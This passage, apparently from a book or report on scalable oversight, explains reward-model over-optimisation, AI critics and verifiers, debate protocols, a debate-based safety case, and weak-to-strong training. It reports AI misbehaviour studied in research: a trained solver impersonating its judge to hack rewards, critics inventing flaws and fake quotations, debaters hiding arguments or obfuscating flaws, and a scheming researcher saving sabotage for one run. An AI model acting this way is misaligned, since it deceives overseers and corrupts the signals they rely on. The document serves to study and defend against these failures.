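The formula given earlier turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. It is close to zero when that probability is near one, and grows as the probability falls toward zero.

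Suppose a person compares two reports on the same honesty test. Report A concludes that the tested model is honest, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.2. Report B points out that the prompts revealed to the tested model that it was being tested, and it gets a score of 0.2. The difference is one point, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to the 0.73 probability that the reward model gave to A. A training step that moved each score by half of 0.73 would lower A to 0.83 and raise B to 0.57. The predicted chance that a person prefers B would then rise from 27% to 43%.

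Training on one report changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar reports change too. This lets a reward model judge reports that nobody has read, but it also spreads any mistake that people make consistently. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a high score means only that a report is better than others, not that it is good.

### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

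A reward model only approximates what people want. If developers select too aggressively for high-scoring answers, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

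They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from what the original model would write. The gold score followed these formulas, where α and β depend on the proxy and the method:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
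- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The table shows this with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than if they had fitted it after seeing those results.

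Random error in the proxy explains part of the effect. If true quality and the error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the mean in true quality. But higher scores would still mean somewhat better answers, so this kind of error can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

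More comparisons and larger reward models helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers had the same effect as stopping early. Collecting fresh judgements during training should also help, since the reward model would then be trained on the unusual answers, but only if people can judge those answers.

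*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much additional comparisons can help. In its simplified model, true quality can improve by at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this bound by only about 37%. In experiments over that range, √(log M) fitted the peak quality very well, although log M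 fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

This is discouraging for alignment research, where expert judgements are scarce and researchers can rarely collect 500 times as many. Both studies probably understate the difficulty, because their simulated judges were right by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only look as if it were grasping a ball. More judgements from the same people would not have corrected this, so the judgements themselves have to get better.

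### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed using models trained on easier tasks to help people judge AI work on harder ones. People train a first agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling. They then use A₁ to help them judge the work of A₂, use A₂ to help them judge A₃, and so on. In one of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another agent helps people review it.

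Suppose the final task is to write a report on whether a model lies under pressure, based on 5,000 transcripts. The chain could look like this:

| Agent | What it learns to do | How a person judges its work |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Find the transcripts relevant to one claim and decide whether they support it | Reads those transcripts without help |
| A₂ | Criticise a whole report, for example because it counts refusals as honest answers | Uses A₁ to find transcripts that would confirm or refute the criticism |
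| A₃ | Write the report | Reads A₂'s criticisms and checks the important ones with A₁ |

The person does not have to read all 5,000 transcripts, but every judgement still comes from a person. But if nobody trains A₂ to check for a control group, A₃ gets no reward for including one and may learn to leave it out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for gaps in it.

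They left open whether errors would build up along the chain. Suppose each agent adds two percentage points of error. If each agent also passes on half of the previous agent's error, the total rises from 2% to 3% and then 3.5%, and never exceeds 4%. If each agent multiplies the previous error by 1.5 instead, the total rises from 2% to 5%, 9.5% and, after four agents, 16.25%. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a chain of critics, and published tests of critics have mostly covered a single step.

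### Testing the help

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested sandwiching, a way to test AI assistance. Researchers choose a task where the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then mark the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. One set of questions came from specialist exams, and the other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable AI assistant.

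| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, so people could evidently catch some of the model's mistakes. But each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each group because that person alone outperformed the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a problem nobody has solved.

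*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the OpenAI summary experiment mentioned earlier. The deliberately misleading summaries were the most informative, because their writers knew what the hidden flaw was. People found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could read up to eight criticisms written by a model. The criticisms helped, but people still missed more than half of the planted flaws even with them.

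McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug.
2. They compared several criticisms of the altered code, already knowing at least one thing that was wrong with it.
3. A reward model learned to predict their ratings.
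4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs were important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because people disagreed more about which criticisms were good.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

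The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When people reviewed the answers that the critic had flagged, they found a serious problem in 24% of them. When a second person reviewed answers without the critic, they found a serious problem in 6%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only flagged answers, but the critic clearly found mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

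McAleese and colleagues did not train a new coding model on the improved judgements because it would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

### Judges that reason, and written rubrics

An ordinary reward model produces a number without an explanation. Many newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a score or choosing an answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that written reasoning matters more for tasks without a known answer, because people can at least inspect the reasons.

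Some developers also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. For the report on lying, a rubric might require a control group, a count of the transcripts and a quotation for each claim. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another uses it to compare two answers. The judge earns a reward when its choice matches the preference in the data. The rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect, but the method still depends on those preferences being right. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly makes the principles behind a reward visible and editable.

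The main weakness of rubrics is that they leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, compared a model before and after training against a rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete and more often included things the rubric asked for, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. A better judge reduced the reward hacking but couldn't prevent it where the rubric omitted an important fault. This is another example of over-optimisation, and it suggests that an alignment report could meet every criterion in a rubric and still reach the wrong conclusion.

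The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a reasoning judge to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 0 (fundamentally wrong), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete and rigorous). DeepSeek trained the judge, called a verifier, to list a proof's problems and predict its grade, then used it as the reward model for the proof writer. Expert graders found that the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

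Other laboratories also use AI judges. Anthropic's automated audits use a judge model to score transcripts, and Mahmoud and colleagues write that many open-ended settings now rely on rubric-based rewards. But a transcript or an essay is harder to grade than a proof, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the same method would produce a reliable judge of alignment research.

### Critics that invent flaws

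A critic that lists many problems is more likely to include a real one, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT but still much more often than people. They could make it more or less cautious by changing how strongly they favoured longer criticisms, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

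DeepSeek's first verifier had an incentive to invent flaws. Its reward was 1 − |predicted grade − true grade|, so if a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier received the full reward for predicting 0.5 even if the error it described did not exist. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so if the verifier invented an error and the meta-verifier gave it a score of zero, the verifier received no reward, even if its grade was right.

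The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before. Meta-verification is the best available way to reduce invented flaws, because checking a specific complaint is easier than searching a whole proof for errors. But the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly. A separate group of experts could check for this by grading analyses from before and after training.

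People can also filter out flaws that an AI critic invents, but only if they are willing to disagree with it. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

### People who defer to the critic

Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because the participants lacked the knowledge to check them. On the exam questions, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. An evaluator this overconfident about a safety report could approve a dangerous model.

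Saunders and colleagues found less reason to worry. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had AI help and 73% when they did not. So the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the ones reviewers wrote themselves, although more than a quarter were invalid either way.

Evaluators can also ask for help that they can check. Bowman's participants did well when they asked the assistant for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. They also learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that people work less effectively with an AI system if they see its answer before trying the problem themselves. A reviewer of an alignment report should therefore probably write down a first judgement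 before reading the critic's comments. None of this helps much when the important question is one of interpretation, and participants also found the assistant least reliable on such questions.

### Errors shared by critic and model

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic would have all the writer's knowledge of a summary's flaws. The disadvantage is that neither will detect a flaw that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a judge with hidden biases may fail to provide reliable oversight.

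Running the same critic several times gives only limited protection against errors, because every run may miss the same one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This rule also rejects more correct proofs than a single check would. If a correct proof has a 97% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it will pass all eight only 78% of the time.

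DeepSeek's training shows how a shared error could become permanent. In the last two rounds, verifiers labelled new proofs without human help. If repeated checks found no genuine problem, the proof received a grade of 1 and became training data for the next verifier. If every check missed a mistake, the next verifier would be trained to accept it. DeepSeek reports that the labels matched expert judgements well in spot checks, which are the right safeguard as long as experts can still find the errors.

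Using critics with different training data should help too, though models that learned from much of the same internet text may still miss the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A person could still treat an unexplained warning as a reason to look more closely.

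### Judging without known answers

All the successful tests above had some way to check who was right. Many questions in alignment research have no such check, and a made-up step in an argument can look exactly like a valid one.

The best approach is to train and test critics on problems where the answers are known, then see how well their skills transfer to problems where they aren't. There is some evidence that such skills transfer. CriticGPT learned mainly from bugs that people had inserted into code, but it also found natural bugs and mistakes in other kinds of text. To test critics of reports on a model's behaviour, researchers could train a model to lie in certain situations, give a critic a report that misses this, and see whether the critic points out the omission.

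This would provide a known answer for faults that researchers can create. Natural faults may be different, as they were in CriticGPT's tests, where the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones. But people had already caught those natural bugs, so the comparison provides little evidence about bugs that everyone missed.

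## Debate between AI systems

When an AI critic reports a flaw, a person still has to decide whether the flaw is real. In a debate, the criticized model can reply, the critic can answer, and so on until the disagreement is small enough for the person to settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly.

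### The game

Two copies of a model play against each other:

1. Both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement, so the debate continues until one debater can no longer change the verdict. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska, so her best strategy is to name the best destination at the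 start.

A reward model can learn to predict human verdicts, so people don't have to judge every debate. After training, users need only the answer from step 2.

The method relies on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

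### A million facts in 20 exchanges

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how much a judge could learn from perfect debaters. They modeled the judge as a computer limited to calculations whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a model provides an answer with evidence, the judge can handle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

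Counting prime numbers is one such problem. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20). Suppose Alice says there are 82,026.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong.
2. Bob points to a half where her number is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to a wrong number.
4. After 20 exchanges, only one number is left. Alice may now have to claim that 1,001 is prime, and the judge can see that it equals 7 × 11 × 13.

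The judge has done some addition and checked one fact out of about a million. Doubling the number of facts would add only one exchange. If Alice and Bob disagreed about how many of 5,000 transcripts contain a lie, 13 exchanges would narrow the dispute to a single transcript. Iterated amplification would need an answer from every branch of the tree of subquestions, while a debate follows only the branch that the debaters dispute.

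Bob makes this possible by leading the judge straight to a mistake. If there were only one mistake, a judge who checked one number at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. To point it out, Bob has to know the right count for every range, and the theorem allows him unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies, since no real model has such power.

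"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's colour, so this was an easier setting than a debate in words.

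### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters often used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers fixed this with cross-examination, in which one debater can question a saved copy of the other from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly.

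They found no fix for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw somewhere, and both debaters know this, but neither can find it.

For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. If he guesses, she divides that range again. To find her mistake, Bob would have to factor the number, which neither of them can do.

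The judge can't side with Bob just because he says that such a long argument must have a mistake he can't find, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random will find the mistake only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might be able to explain why factoring is unusually hard. But they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. In these arguments, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Because the debater never has to work out which subclaims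 are false, it can't reveal where the flaw is.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only two kinds of argument: those small enough for a random search to find a flaw, and those robust enough to survive a few flaws. This limit would exclude a lot of expert knowledge, because experts are often right to be 90% confident in something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

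One response is to make the honest side's job easier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting why every piece of code works, so the approach loses the reduction in work that made the prime-counting debate attractive.

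### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the short path through the tree but changed the debaters' roles. Bob only has to estimate how likely Alice's claims are to be true, rather than find a flaw in her argument. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
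2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination using these probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true. It compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. If Alice predicted the direction of the difference correctly, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If she got it wrong, she loses and he gains.
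5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, so the players settle against the judge's verdict.

The possible rewards grow with each round, so the comparison with human judgement counts the most.

Suppose Alice tries the factoring trick with four ranges, one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he says that exactly one of her four subclaims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so she breaks even on average. Hiding the flaw therefore no longer helps her unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

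Suppose instead that Alice is honest, and that her claim is true and depends on all four subclaims being true. Bob could dishonestly give the claim a 20% probability by saying there is an 80% chance that exactly one subclaim is false. If he spreads that chance evenly, he gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true, so his error on any one of them is only 20 percentage points instead of 80. After another such round his error would be five points, and after ten it would be less than one in a million, which would leave the human judge almost nothing to correct.

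The protocol therefore works best for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend too much on small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. The table shows what this means for four true subclaims and ten rounds.

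| The conclusion holds if | ρ | ρ^10 |
|---|---|---|
| All four subclaims are true | 4 | About 1,000,000 |
| At least three are true | 2 | About 1,000 |
| At least two are true | 4/3 | About 18 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol favours arguments with several independent lines of evidence. They compare this to code review, where a reviewer may be unsure about any one test but the tests together make it likely that the code works. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them, so the researchers suggest requiring formal proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for the rest.

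If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still beat her on average, so the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right. It is then safe but not useful. The guarantee that training rewards correct answers also depends on other assumptions:

- Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that might come up.
- The human judgements at the end are right.
- Training finds strategies that neither debater can improve much, given that Alice commits to hers first and Bob responds.
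- Developers only need the right incentives across many questions. The winner of a single debate may still be wrong.

Bob's job may also be hard to learn. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only limited computing power beyond Alice's, but the procedure for constructing him requires the right answers. The bound on his size also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, and going from four to ten multiplies part of it by about 650,000. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

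### Debates in front of weak judges

In early experiments with language models, the debaters often had information that the judges lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had stronger models debate questions about a text that weaker judges could not see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But some of this benefit may have come from the debaters quoting useful passages.

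Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic problems. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. In alignment research, reviewers can lack information because nobody can read every transcript, but they may also misjudge an experiment when they can see all of it.

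In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic also argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker judge then decided whether it was correct. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

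| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the last two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on debate.

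Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critic would have provided nearly all of the benefit. Most of that benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which training would otherwise reward.

Debate has also helped human judges, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

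Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. But the debate group started lower, and because judges chose between two statements, guessing would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting.

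AI judges had mixed results in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. This is a problem for any plan that replaces human judges with weaker models to save time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about 91% on average. They fitted curves to models' results in four games and used the curves to study nested oversight, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one, as in the bootstrapping loop described earlier. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the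 time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about hidden identities), 10.0% in finding back doors in code and 9.4% in wargames. All four rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Even debate's success rate of about half would be far too low for a chain of safety decisions.

### Training models by debate

These experiments mostly tested whether debates help a judge, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way at Google DeepMind. The model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

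For comparison, they trained a model with a judge that saw Alice's solution without any criticism. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more valuable than the small improvement in peak accuracy, because developers who lack correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

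This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, but Kenton and colleagues had to restrict Bob heavily. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may matter more in training than in Elasky's tests, because training can teach a critic to bluff.

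Another of their experiments bears on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell, because it shows that a critic can know an answer is wrong and still lose the debate. They used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth. In a separate test he learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway.

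Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also found that debate training improved accuracy on mathematics. In their experiments, however, the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. The two teams used different models and problems, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Nobody has yet shown that debate training helps on questions without a clear answer, which include most of the hard questions in alignment research.

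### A safety case for an automated researcher

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what debate would have to achieve before a company could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI system that does research, including alignment research, inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

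The company would use debate to train the system to give correct answers, then run one copy in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers would send the copy a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer. It would work for perhaps 12 hours and send back a paper, and the company would then reset the datacentre. The company would keep using debates to judge the system's actions during this work, and would keep training the system on the verdicts. It would use the paper only if the paper passed all of several further debates.

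The argument needs all of the following to be true:

| Requirement | Support so far |
|---|---|
| The debaters play as well as they can and don't hold back good arguments to stop training from reinforcing them | No reliable way to check |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | The prover-estimator theorem, under its assumptions |
| Small errors rarely change the conclusion | No evidence offered |
| Step-by-step arguments can establish what researchers need to know | Theoretical arguments, though research taste may not fit |
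| Human judges, and the models that imitate them, have few systematic biases | Limited; trial debates could test this |
| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Continued training, if the company sets it up properly |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't work together | Threat modelling still to do; the resets should help |

Buhl and colleagues judged the argument "not strong with current techniques". The gap in the first row is especially serious. If a model deliberately avoids certain arguments in training, its debates may appear to have settled on honest play when they haven't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is relevant to the row about human judges. The instructions to its debaters fix their evidence and conclusion but vary how they connect the two, which tests whether an argument's style can sway a judge when the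 facts stay the same.

Even an accurate system would need a very low error rate to make sabotage unlikely. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions and sabotage takes five bad ones. If errors are independent and occur 0.1% of the time, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. At an error rate of 1%, about 97% of runs will. A scheming system might also behave perfectly in most runs and save its bad actions for one important run, without changing its average error rate.

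*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to use one to justify deploying a finished system. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, whose argument includes the training method and continued training. But the sketch still starts with a chosen method and a few threats, and it examines only research sabotage in detail.

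The sketch also assumes low stakes, meaning that a few mistakes could not cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues hope that a system in such a setting could do the alignment research needed for more dangerous ones. But the stakes are not low for a paper that estimates whether the next model is scheming, because a company might deploy that model because of one wrong conclusion. Debating each claim in the paper separately would not solve this if several pieces of evidence shared the same error.

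## Claude agents on weak-to-strong training, April 2026

Debate and AI critics are meant to improve the feedback that a model learns from. Weak-to-strong training instead aims to produce a model that does better than its teacher, even though the teacher's feedback contains mistakes. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested this in 2023, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to a group of Claude agents.

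### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people train models more capable than themselves. The team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they had a small model take the place of the people:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples.
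2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. For comparison, train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The student might learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from predicting text, perhaps including what safe code looks like, so the labels may only need to indicate which question to answer. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperforms its teacher.

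How much a student can improve on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat answers 60% of the time. If its mistakes are random, most labels for any type of example are still correct, and a student with enough examples could learn to choose correctly nearly every time. But if the teacher is wrong because it always picks the longer answer, the student can learn that rule instead and do no better than the teacher. The mistakes of real weak models follow patterns, which makes them much harder to correct than random ones.

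The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 scores 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 scores 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Even a student with a PGR of 1 only matches the ceiling, so in this example it would still be wrong 20% of the time.

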